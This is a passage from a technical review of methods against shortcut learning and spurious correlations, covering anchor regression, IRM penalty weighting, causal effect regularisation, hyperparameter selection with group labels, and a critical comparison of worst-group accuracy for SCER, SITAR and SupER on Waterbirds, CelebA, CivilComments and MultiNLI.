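Yang and colleagues trained a network on Stanford's CheXpert dataset to recognise scans without findings. On Stanford scans, it wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate. On Boston scans, that rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A penalty applied to the Stanford data could not have closed this gap, because the gap was absent from that data.

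DANN still had the smallest fairness gap at new hospitals, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute. Choosing the network whose features encoded the least information about the attribute also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as $10^{-117}$ for these comparisons, but a rank test on 42 combinations can't produce a value that small. They seem to have applied the test to 1,000 resamples of the same combinations, so the p-values greatly overstate the certainty.

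The gap can also shrink because the better-served group does worse, so a smaller gap does not always mean higher worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues limited this risk by excluding networks whose overall AUROC in Boston fell too far below that of the best ERM network.

These studies did not test IRM. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx, which it used as baselines for its own extension of IRM, clearly outperformed ERM on eye-disease images from several datasets. This result does not show how IRM and VREx would compare with rebalancing on a known shortcut.

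Later work questions whether removing demographic information is the right goal. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removing it has fundamental limits when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Any benefit therefore has to come when the two differ, such as when the test data come from a new hospital.

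In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared plain independence from the attribute with conditional independence given the label. They trained on CheXpert after removing half the women with the disease, and made the features of men and women as similar as their method allowed. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the gap in error rates between men and women with the same diagnosis was 10 points with ERM, 5 with plain independence and 2 with conditional independence. AUROC fell by only one point with either kind of independence.

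Plain independence did much more damage on a Dutch tabular dataset, where it raised the gap from 5 to 31 points and lowered AUROC from 90% to 71%. With conditional independence, the gap was 3 points and AUROC was 89%. On the oedema task, however, conditional independence widened the difference between the sexes in the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 8 points with ERM to 13.

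Parikh and colleagues suggest that adversarial removal helped in earlier studies because it removed the attribute only partly and so acted as a mild regulariser. In their X-ray experiments, a new classifier could still predict sex from the features with an AUROC of 60% or more after the strongest penalty. Their explanation could reconcile their results with DANN's success at new hospitals, but they did not test on images from another hospital. They simulated every shift by changing how common the outcome was in each group.

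## Sensitivity studies: how the penalty is weighted

The right penalty weight depends on the data. In the worked IRM example, the weight needed to favour the core feature rose from about 12 to about 300 when the environments became more alike. Developers usually choose the weight by trial and error. In anchor regression, a method for linear models, the weight has an exact meaning.

### Anchor regression

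Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, predict a quantity $Y$ from inputs $X$ with data from several sources, such as experimental batches. The anchor $A$ is a variable that records the source. It may influence the other variables, but none of them influences it. For a predictor with coefficients $b$, the method minimises an objective that we can write as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] + (\gamma - 1)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\,Y - X^\top b \mid A\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

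The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is large when the predictor is systematically too high or too low in some batches. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is $\gamma - 1$, and $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the highest expected squared error over a set of shifted distributions. The shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and their squared size is at most $\gamma$ times the squared size seen in training. Setting $\gamma = 5$ thus protects against shifts up to $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$ times as large as those in the training data.

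In their example, $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a hidden variable $H$ affects both $X$ and $Y$:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

$H$ and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. $X$ and $Y$ could be the activity of two genes, $H$ that of a third gene that nobody measured, and $A$ the batch. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, but least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67 because a high $X$ tends to occur with a high $H$. The extra 0.67 acts as a shortcut, and it makes predictions misleading when something other than $H$ changes $X$.

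For this example, the solution is $b = (4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. If $A$ takes a fixed value $t$ in a new batch, the expected squared errors are:

| $\gamma$ | Coefficient $b$ | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2.24$ | $t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

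With no limit on $\gamma$, the method recovers the true causal coefficient, whose error is the same for every shift. This error is lower than the error at $\gamma = 5$ only for shifts larger than about 3.5, so $\gamma = 5$ is more accurate for a developer who expects smaller shifts.

The guarantee also covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the variables. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of $X$. The true causal coefficient then did worse than least squares at every strength they tried.

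Even with this theory, choosing $\gamma$ requires a guess about future shifts. Bühlmann (2020), in *Rejoinder*, writes that he and his co-authors have no fully satisfactory way to choose it. He suggests basing $\gamma$ on how strong future shifts will be relative to the differences already seen. A developer can instead hold out one environment at a time and choose the $\gamma$ that minimises the worst error on the held-out environments, which assumes that new environments will resemble the old ones.

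### Weights and schedules in deep networks

The proof relies on a linear model and squared error, so $\lambda$ has no such meaning for a deep network. The closest result is a bound proved by Makar and colleagues, which limits the extra risk on shifted data to twice the MMD of the trained network. However, a developer cannot use the bound to work out which $\lambda$ will produce a given MMD.

IRM penalty weights are not comparable between implementations. Grunenwald and colleagues used weights of 100 and 1,000 in their main-text experiments. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, tried weights between $10^{14}$ and $5 \times 10^{15}$, because the gradient penalty was otherwise tiny compared with the classification loss. If a weight of $10^{15}$ brings the penalty to about 1, the gradient is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. That is close to the rounding error of the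 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, so their IRM results may partly reflect numerical noise.

Developers must also decide whether to change the weight during training. Makar and colleagues keep it constant. The original IRM code of Arjovsky and colleagues starts with a small weight and switches to a much larger one partway through. A large weight from the start can be harmful because a network that gives every input a score of zero has no IRMv1 penalty, and training may settle on that solution before the network has learned anything useful. With a warm-up, the network first learns features that predict the label, including the shortcut, and the penalty then changes how it uses them. Developers then have to tune the length of the warm-up as well.

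When there are several spurious attributes, each can have its own weight, as in the CACM method of Kaur and colleagues. This is useful if one shortcut is much stronger than another, but the number of weight combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Trying every combination of four possible weights for each of three attributes takes 64 training runs.

### Two-step selection

Ordinary cross-validation is a poor way to choose $\lambda$ if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because a network that uses the shortcut will score well. Makar and colleagues therefore check the penalty separately, using validation data with attribute labels:

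1. For each trained model, compute the weighted MMD on every validation fold. Discard the model if a t-test finds that its MMD differs significantly from zero ($p < 0.05$).
2. Choose the best-performing model from those that remain.

The procedure also selects the bandwidth of the MMD kernel, which determines how fine a difference between distributions the penalty can detect.

The first step is necessary because a network can overfit an MMD penalty. Unlike a penalty on the size of the network's weights, MMD depends on the data, so a flexible network can match the feature distributions on the training images without matching them on new images.

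In the ablation on bird photographs, two-step selection did better than ordinary cross-validation, especially on test sets far from the training distribution. This was true whether or not training used the weights that make label and attribute independent.

The t-test can pass a model because its MMD estimates vary widely across folds, even if their average is large. With five folds, a model whose MMD averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10 passes, whereas one that averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 fails. The estimator that Makar and colleagues give in their paper also cannot be negative, so it averages above zero even for features that are independent of the attribute. A limit on the size of the MMD would avoid the first problem, but someone would have to choose the limit.

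### Causal Effect Regularization

Kumar and colleagues address a related problem, in which a developer has labels for several attributes but does not know which are spurious. Their method, AutoACER, estimates how much each attribute affects the label, then trains the classifier so that the attribute affects its predictions by the same amount.

The causal effect of a binary attribute is how much switching it from 0 to 1 changes the probability of a positive label. This effect is zero for a spurious attribute. Kumar and colleagues estimate it in two ways. For the "direct" estimator, they train a network to predict the label from the input and the attribute, then measure how much the prediction changes when they change only the attribute. The "Riesz" estimator uses a deep-learning method designed to adjust for confounding.

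The second stage adds the following penalty, again multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - \hat e_i\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output, $x^{(i)}$ is the same input with attribute $i$ changed, and $\hat e_i$ is the estimated effect. If the estimate is zero, any change in the output increases the penalty. This penalty is closer to the definition of counterfactual invariance than an MMD penalty is, but it requires altered inputs. To create these, Kumar and colleagues rotated images of digits and used the language model GPT-3.5 to convert tweets between African-American English and standard American English.

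They prove that the data determine the effect in two settings. In the first, the label depends only on the input, as when annotators see just the text, and the developer can generate altered inputs. In the second, the developer has recorded every attribute that affects the label. The method has no guarantee for anti-causal tasks, which include Veitch and colleagues' task with film reviews and Makar and colleagues' task with bird photographs.

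#### When the estimates are wrong

A hidden common cause can make the estimates very inaccurate. Kumar and colleagues generated short texts in which a hidden variable affected the label and was correlated with the spurious attribute. These are the estimated effects as that correlation grew:

| Agreement between hidden variable and spurious attribute | Spurious attribute (true effect 0): direct, Riesz | Core attribute (true effect 0.29): direct, Riesz |
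|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.01, 0.06 | 0.25, 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.24, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.37, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.49, 0.58 | 0.31, 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.31, 0.29 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method can tolerate inaccurate estimates if their ranking is correct. In this version, the classifier is linear, each attribute has its own features, and the penalty on a feature's coefficient is proportional to $1/|\hat e_i|$. The simplest case has one core feature and one spurious feature, and the squares of their coefficients must sum to 1.

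Suppose the estimated effects are 0.30 for the core attribute and 0.15 for the spurious one, whose true effect is zero. The penalty is then 3.3 for a classifier that uses only the core feature, 6.7 for one that uses only the shortcut and 7.1 for an equal mixture. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore selects the core feature even though the spurious attribute's estimate is wrong, but it would select the shortcut if that estimate were the larger of the two.

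In the table, both estimators rank the shortcut above the core attribute from 80% agreement onwards, so this result cannot explain why the method still worked at those levels. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately supplied wrong effects for the spurious attribute, but these hardly changed accuracy at 99% agreement and $\lambda = 10$. Even with a target effect of 1, the classifier barely responded to the attribute, which they describe as a form of self-correction.

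The printed penalty suggests a simpler explanation. Let $d$ be the rise in the classifier's output when the attribute goes from 0 to 1. For examples that start with the attribute at 1, the penalty is $(d - \hat e)^2$. For those that start at 0, the output changes in the opposite direction, so the penalty is $(-d - \hat e)^2$. If the two groups are equally common, the average is $d^2 + \hat e^2$, which is lowest at $d = 0$ whatever the estimate $\hat e$. If the code follows this formula, the penalty discourages any response to a balanced attribute and would suppress a core attribute too. Kumar and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and their tests focused on spurious attributes.

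#### Results

Kumar and colleagues compared AutoACER with ERM, Just Train Twice, IRM and a method that classifies each attribute as spurious or not and then trains on altered copies of the inputs. They measured the mean of majority and minority accuracy, as well as sensitivity, which is how much the predicted probability changes when the spurious attribute changes.

On the generated texts with a hidden common cause, AutoACER had the best accuracy at every level of correlation. On the digits, its accuracy was similar to that of most other methods, but its sensitivity was much lower. On real tweets labelled by sentiment, it had the lowest sensitivity, but its accuracy was no better than ERM's. Training on altered copies gave the best accuracy on the tweets, including on the worst group, although its sensitivity was higher than ERM's.

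Low sensitivity is weak evidence for the method, because the penalty directly reduces it. The tweet results also show that a classifier can become less sensitive to a known attribute without becoming more accurate on the groups where the attribute misleads. Kumar and colleagues could not fully explain the accuracy gain from altered copies. When they combined the copies with their penalty, the gain was similar and sensitivity was lower.

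### When a penalty suppresses core features

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, study what happens when a penalty treats core features and shortcuts alike. They fit a linear model to three kinds of feature: known concepts, which experts have identified as causes of the outcome; unknown concepts, which are also causes but which the developer can't distinguish from shortcuts; and the shortcuts themselves.

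They compare four penalties:

- L1 adds up the absolute coefficients and tends to set many of them to zero.
- L2 adds up the squared coefficients and tends to spread weight across correlated features.
- Expert yielded estimates (EYE) combines the two, favouring sparse coefficients for unidentified features and spread-out ones for known concepts.
- Causal effect regularisation divides each squared coefficient by the feature's estimated effect, as in the simplified version of Kumar and colleagues' method.

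L1 and L2 leave the known concepts unpenalised. Hong and colleagues show that L1 can strengthen a shortcut. If a shortcut is perfectly correlated with an unknown concept, L1 may give all the weight to the shortcut. They also claim that L2 and causal effect regularisation never increase a shortcut's coefficient.

The claim about L2 fails in a simple case. Let the outcome equal a core feature $U$, and let a shortcut $S$ have a correlation of 0.9 with $U$, with both scaled to variance 1. Least squares finds the right answer, but an L2 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ does not:

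| Penalty | Coefficient of $U$ | Coefficient of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Causal effect, with estimates of 1 for $U$ and 0.001 for $S$ | 0.91 | 0.001 |

L2 shrinks a combination of features most when the combination varies little in the data. Here $U + S$ varies a lot and $U - S$ very little, because the features usually move together. The penalty cuts the weight on the sum by 5% and the weight on the difference by 50%. The model needs the difference to separate the core feature from the shortcut, so it ends up with less weight on the core feature and some on the shortcut. The causal effect penalty mostly avoids this because its estimates of the features' effects are right. If its estimates were 1 for both features, it would behave exactly like L2.

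The proof seems to go wrong because it shows that coefficients shrink for combinations of features and then applies that result to each feature separately. Hong and colleagues' experiments also contradict the claim. They generated data with two known concepts, two unknown concepts and one shortcut whose correlations disappeared at test time. When the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts, every penalty suppressed it, because the model could get the same information from unpenalised features. When it was also correlated with unknown concepts, L1, L2 and EYE increased the model's dependence on it.

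Causal effect regularisation succeeded in both cases, but Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1. This gave the method almost perfect information, which it did not have in Kumar and colleagues' tests. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

They also varied the strength of the penalties on other data, with different results:

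- On Colored MNIST, where colour matched the label in training and reversed at test time, raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 increased AUROC by nearly 0.9. Such a large gain is possible because a classifier that follows reversed colours ranks almost every pair of images wrongly.
- On MultiNLI, strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation words but also made the predictions worse.
- On hospital records, they predicted the length of stay in intensive care after adding ten artificial shortcuts strongly correlated with the outcome. Here the penalties did little to remove the shortcuts.

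These results show that a penalty weight that works on one dataset can be useless or harmful on another with a different correlation structure. They don't show how often MMD and adversarial penalties damage core features in deep networks, because those penalties act on the distribution of a network's outputs or features, whereas the penalties studied here act on the coefficients of separate features.

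### Choosing the weight by average or worst-group accuracy

The choice of $\lambda$ can depend on which validation score is used, even when the trained networks are the same. Suppose a penalty lowers accuracy on majority examples by 2 points and raises it on minority examples by 20. If 5% of the validation set are minority examples, average accuracy falls by 0.9 points, so a developer who maximises average accuracy will reject the penalty. One who maximises worst-group accuracy will probably keep it. On ActorCorr, for instance, ERM has higher overall accuracy than IRM with a weight of 100, but IRM has higher accuracy on reviews with a misleading name.

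If half of the validation set were minority examples, the same penalty would raise average accuracy by 9 points. Balancing the set this way requires group labels, so a developer who tunes on a balanced set benefits from those labels even when using average accuracy.

The developer's choice of score depends on the information available:

| Score used to choose $\lambda$ | Information needed |
|---|---|
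| Average accuracy on a random part of the training data | class labels only |
| Lowest accuracy over groups inferred by an algorithm | class labels, and groups that reflect the shortcut |
| Worst-group accuracy | group labels on the validation set |
| Accuracy on data from the test distribution | labelled examples from after the shift |

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) calls the last option oracle validation. Kaur and colleagues used it for their planted shortcuts.

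Many methods described as needing no group labels still use them for tuning. *Just Train Twice* states this openly. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) separates methods that use group labels only for validation from those that never use them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses every method's settings and training checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including those of methods designed to work without group labels. This treats all the methods equally, but the results do not show how well a label-free method would perform for someone without group labels.

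A developer who has group labels for validation data could also use them to retrain a model's last layer, so last-layer retraining is a natural comparison for any method tuned with such labels. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing models than for training them, which suggests that tuning with these labels can provide substantial hidden supervision.

Noise in worst-group accuracy affects the choice of $\lambda$. If the true accuracy on waterbirds over land is 80%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with the 133 such images in the Waterbirds validation set, and 11 points with the 14 expected in a randomly drawn set. A developer who compares 20 values of $\lambda$ on 14 images may choose the one that scored best by chance.

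Some researchers infer the validation groups instead. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by their visual features, assigns validation images to the same clusters and tunes on the resulting groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) divides the validation set with an environment-inference algorithm, splits each part by class and selects the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Both report that selecting models with inferred groups works well in their experiments.

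*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* relies on the observation that minority examples are more common among those with a high loss. Mislabelled examples can have a high loss too. If they dominate an inferred group, the developer will choose the $\lambda$ that best fits the wrong labels.

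## Benchmark comparisons of worst-group accuracy

Researchers who propose a new penalty usually report its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI alongside the scores of older methods. These tables are the most direct evidence on whether penalties beat group DRO, last-layer retraining (DFR) or Just Train Twice (JTT). However, researchers tune their own method and may copy the other scores from earlier papers.

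Three recent methods, SCER, SITAR and SupER, differ mainly in how they find the shortcut. SCER uses group labels, SITAR assumes that the shortcut is whatever correlates best with the class label, and SupER relies on a second model that can locate a bird in a picture.

### SCER: a penalty on the direction between group means

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* adds two terms to group DRO. The combined method, SCER, needs a group label on every training example. On Waterbirds, it works as follows:

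1. Average the embeddings (the features that enter the final layer) within each group.
2. For each kind of bird, take the absolute difference between its averages over land and over water. The mean of these differences is the spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$.
3. For each background, take the absolute difference between the averages for landbirds and waterbirds. The mean of these is the core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$.
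4. Measure how strongly the final layer responds to each direction.

With $m$ classes, final-layer weights $\beta_j$ for class $j$, and embedding covariance $\Sigma$, the response to the spurious direction is

$$L_{\text{spur}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\beta_j^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top \Sigma\, \beta_j}}$$

and $L_{\text{core}}$ has the same form. Training minimises

$$\text{group DRO loss} + \lambda_{\text{spur}} L_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}} L_{\text{core}}$$

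SCER's penalty divides by the standard deviation of a class's score across images, so the encoder can't lower it just by shrinking its features. With ordinary vector lengths instead, worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 72.8% to 70.0%, slightly below the 70.7% of plain group DRO.

The theory behind the penalty covers an idealised case with two classes and almost no minority examples. The embeddings in every group are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the background shifts them equally in both classes. Let $s$ be the change in the classifier's score when the background changes and $c$ the change when the bird does, both in standard deviations. The worst-group error is $\Phi\big((s-c)/2\big)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. With $c = 3$ and $s = 1$, the error is 16% on the minority groups and 2% on the majority. If training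 reduces $s$ to zero, the error is 7% in every group.

The printed loss differs from this theory in two ways. First, the absolute values discard the signs of the differences. Suppose waterbirds have average embeddings of (2, 0) over water and (0, 2) over land. The true difference is (2, −2), but the formula uses (2, 2). A classifier with weights (1, −1) depends heavily on the background, yet its response to (2, 2) is zero. Second, the loss averages over classes. In a two-class network, training pushes the two weight vectors in opposite directions, and if they are exact opposites, their responses cancel for any $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. If the code follows these formulas, the terms may help for a reason other than the theoretical one.

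The ablations support the method on Colored MNIST but are less convincing on CelebA. On Colored MNIST with 95% agreement between colour and label, group DRO reached 70.7%, each term alone raised this to 71.6%, and both together gave 72.8%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% without the core term, 91.0% without the spurious term and 91.4% at best. With neither term, it was 89.0%, but the mean and spread in that row are identical to those of a group DRO result copied from another paper, so some of the two-point gap may come from differences in code or tuning.

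### SITAR: noise on whatever correlates with the label

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, look for the shortcut without attribute labels. Their method, SITAR, attaches a classifier to a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an extra weight $\beta$ that pushes the parts of its code towards independence. For each batch of images:

1. The encoder turns each image into a code $z$, and a decoder reconstructs the image from it.
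2. For each part $z_j$ of the code, the method computes $v_j$, the absolute correlation between that part and the class label.
3. It adds noise in proportion to this correlation, $\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha v_j e_j$, where $e_j$ is a standard normal random number.
4. The classifier $f$ learns to predict the label from the noisy code and to give the same output for the clean and noisy codes.

The training loss is

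$$L_{\text{VAE}} + \ell\big(f(\bar z), y\big) + \lambda\, \lVert f(z) - f(\bar z) \rVert^2$$

For a linear classifier with one output and weights $w_j$, the last term averages $\lambda \alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 w_j^2$, which is an L2 penalty that is heavier on the parts of the code that predict the label best. On Colored MNIST, the part that controlled colour had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, so its weight is penalised 13 times as heavily as the weight of a part with a correlation of 0.2. Unlike a dependence penalty, SITAR leaves the shortcut in the representation and makes the classifier less sensitive to it.

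SITAR assumes that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than any single part of the code that describes the core feature. This is plausible when the shortcut is simple and the core feature is spread over many parts. If a core feature occupied one part and predicted the label better than the shortcut did, SITAR would suppress the core feature more. Colored MNIST suits the assumption because label noise limits the correlation between digit shape and label to 0.5, while the correlation between colour and label is 0.8 when they agree 90% of the time.

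On this dataset, Pal and colleagues kept all settings fixed and varied how often colour agreed with the label in training. After the colours reversed, SITAR's accuracy was 71.5% for 90% agreement and 70.3% for 100%, compared with 61.2% and 0% for JTT and 27.3% and 0% for ERM. When colour was uninformative, SITAR scored 69.9% and ERM 73.8%, so the penalty lowers accuracy by about four points if there is no shortcut to remove. Adding the same amount of noise to every part of the code did not help, and neither did SITAR with a small $\beta$, which left colour spread over many parts.

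### SupER: telling the network what the task is about

In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) begin with a thought experiment in which every waterbird in the training set is over water and every landbird is over land, with labels 0 and 1. The same images and labels could equally well be used to train a classifier of backgrounds, so the data don't show which task the developer wants, but the word "bird" does. They call this word the superclass, a more general category that includes all the classes.

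Their method, SupER, uses CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text:

1. Given the prompt "a bird", CLIP produces a map $M$ with high values in the regions that support this description. The map $1-M$ marks the rest of the image.
2. A β-VAE encodes the image in two codes, $z_{\text{rel}}$ for the bird and $z_{\text{irr}}$ for everything else.
3. Each code has its own classifier for the label. Gradients show which regions each classifier uses, which gives two more maps, $A_{\text{rel}}$ and $A_{\text{irr}}$.
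4. Training pushes $A_{\text{rel}}$ towards $M$ and $A_{\text{irr}}$ towards $1-M$.
5. At test time, only the classifier on $z_{\text{rel}}$ makes predictions.

The full objective is

$$\ell_{\text{rel}} + \ell_{\text{irr}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{VAE}} + \lambda_2\Big(\lVert M - A_{\text{rel}}\rVert^2 + \lVert (1-M) - A_{\text{irr}}\rVert^2\Big) + \lambda_3 \lVert \omega_{\text{rel}}\rVert^2$$

where $\omega_{\text{rel}}$ contains the weights of the first classifier. The last term encourages that classifier to spread its weight over many bird features.

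Liu and colleagues justify this spreading with a theorem about least squares. Two features are strongly correlated in training and uncorrelated at test time, and only one determines the outcome. With 100 training examples, a training correlation of 0.95 and all variances equal to 1 (both features, the noise and the predictable part of the outcome), the extra test error is 0.01 for a model that uses only the right feature, 0.21 for one that uses both and 1.91 for one that uses only the wrong feature. It is therefore best to drop a feature known to be irrelevant, but to keep both if either might be the right one.

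The superclass helps only if the shortcut lies outside the object that the superclass names. On CelebA, the map for "person" would cover both the hair and the face, so it would not direct the classifier away from signs of gender.

### Comparing methods that use the same labels

The next table arranges published scores by the group labels each method uses. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over runs where the source reports one, and average accuracy in brackets. "Copied" means the researchers took the score from an earlier paper instead of running the method.

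| Method | Where it uses group labels | Backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCER | training, validation | ResNet-50, BERT | 91.2 ± 0.2 (92.1) | 91.4 ± 0.1 (92.7) | 74.0 ± 1.0 (81.7) | 76.8 ± 0.5 (80.4) |
| Group DRO, copied | training, validation | ResNet-50, BERT | 78.6 ± 1.0 (88.8) | 89.0 ± 0.7 (91.4) | 70.6 ± 1.2 (81.8) | 76.0 ± 0.7 (81.1) |
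| Reweighting, copied | training, validation | ResNet-50, BERT | 86.9 ± 0.7 (91.8) | 89.7 ± 0.2 (91.9) | 72.5 ± 0.0 (82.5) | 68.8 ± 0.4 (81.0) |
| MMD penalty, copied | training, validation | ResNet-50, BERT | 83.9 ± 1.4 (93.0) | 24.4 ± 2.0 (92.5) | 54.5 ± 1.4 (84.6) | 69.1 ± 1.5 (78.8) |
| IRM, copied | training, validation | ResNet-50, BERT | 74.5 ± 1.5 (88.4) | 63.0 ± 2.5 (94.7) | 63.2 ± 0.8 (85.5) | 63.6 ± 1.3 (77.8) |
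| DFR, copied | held-out set | ResNet-50, BERT | 91.0 ± 0.3 (92.3) | 90.4 ± 0.1 (91.9) | 69.6 ± 0.2 (83.3) | 68.5 ± 0.2 (81.7) |
| JTT, copied | validation | ResNet-50, BERT | 72.0 ± 0.3 (88.8) | 70.0 ± 10.2 (90.4) | 64.3 ± 1.5 (83.3) | 69.1 ± 0.1 (80.9) |
| ERM, copied | validation | ResNet-50, BERT | 69.1 ± 4.7 (84.1) | 62.6 ± 1.5 (95.1) | 63.7 ± 1.1 (85.4) | 66.8 ± 0.5 (80.9) |
| SITAR | validation | ResNet-50 | 87.3 (93.1) | 81.1 (92.9) | – | – |
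| JTT, copied for SITAR | validation | ResNet-50 | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | – | – |
| SupER | validation | ResNet-50, CLIP | 84.4 ± 2.3 (87.3) | – | – | – |
| JTT, rerun for SupER | validation | ResNet-50 | 86.4 ± 1.0 (89.5) | – | – | – |

(Dashes mark datasets left out of this comparison.)

The first eight rows come from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, which reports its own results for SCER and copies the other seven rows from *Change is Hard*, a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The SCER paper lists reweighting and MMD among the methods that work without attribute labels, but the versions it uses must need such labels. An MMD penalty between backgrounds requires background labels. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST from 30.9% to 73.4%, which class weights alone could not do because the classes are balanced.

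SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, and its clearest gains over DFR are on text. But DFR uses no group labels in training, and on Waterbirds it is only 0.2 points behind, a difference of about one image among the 642 test images of waterbirds over land. SCER's main results table reasonably includes only methods that use group labels throughout, so it omits DFR and doesn't show how close a method with fewer labels comes.

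Among the methods that also use training labels, group DRO is the natural comparison, because SCER is group DRO with a penalty added. The copied group DRO score of 78.6% on Waterbirds is unusually low. SCER's developers acknowledge that early stopping matters for group DRO and add a second comparison, in which they adopt another paper's experimental setup and copy its group DRO scores:

| Dataset | Group DRO with early stopping, copied | SCER |
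|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 91.7 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | 90.6 ± 1.6 | 91.9 ± 0.3 |
| MultiNLI | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| CivilComments, four groups | 80.4 | 82.9 |

SCER's lead on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.0. Its largest remaining lead, on MultiNLI, depends on a weak baseline, since Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 77.7% on that dataset in 2019 with early-stopped group DRO. Their best tuned group DRO scored 91.4% on Waterbirds, between SCER's two results.

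The standard deviations in these tables reflect only differences between training runs, not the uncertainty that comes from having few test images in the rarest groups. On CelebA, a one-point lead amounts to fewer than two test images of blond men.

IRM gains little from its labels. It is within half a point of ERM on CelebA and CivilComments and three points below it on MultiNLI. The MMD penalty does well on Waterbirds but falls to 24.4% on CelebA, 38 points below ERM. The theory of causal constraints predicts poor accuracy on CelebA, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. A penalty that makes features independent of gender therefore conflicts with predicting hair colour. But the same conflict exists on Waterbirds, so the theory doesn't explain why MMD does well there.

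When group labels are used only for validation, SITAR and SupER have no clear advantage over JTT in worst-group accuracy. SITAR leads JTT by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and ties with it on CelebA, where its average accuracy is almost five points higher. However, Pal and colleagues report no spread for these results, and they say in one place that the ResNet-50 is frozen and in another that it is fine-tuned. Their tables don't include results for group DRO, DFR or IRM. SupER is two points behind JTT on Waterbirds, a gap of about one standard deviation.

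### Copied baselines, tuning and saturated tests

JTT appears three times in the table because its Waterbirds score ranges from 72.0% to 86.7%. SITAR leads the highest of these scores by 0.6 points and the lowest by 15. Group DRO varies almost as much. Liu and colleagues got 87.2% when they reran it, while the copied scores are 78.6% and 90.7%. These differences are larger than most leads reported for new methods, so the choice of baseline can decide the result.

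Rerunning a baseline does not guarantee a fair comparison. SCER's developers compare it with two other recent methods that use group labels: PDE, which starts from a small balanced dataset and gradually adds the rest, and ElRep, which penalises the size of the representation. On Waterbirds and CelebA, their scores range from 88.8% to 91.4% and come from the papers that introduced them. On MultiNLI, where SCER's developers trained both methods themselves, average accuracy was only 69%, 12 points below ERM, and neither method beat ERM on the worst group. Both were also below ERM on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. PDE and ElRep may transfer badly to new datasets, but an average so far below ERM could also mean that they needed more tuning.

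Liu and colleagues tuned SupER much more closely than the baselines. They chose its settings for each dataset by grid search, and the resulting weight on CLIP's guidance ranges from 1 to 80. For the baselines, they tried three learning rates and two weight decay values, kept the batch size and number of epochs chosen for SupER, and took the other settings from the original papers where possible. Close tuning is less of a concern for SITAR, because Pal and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all their experiments with pretrained networks.

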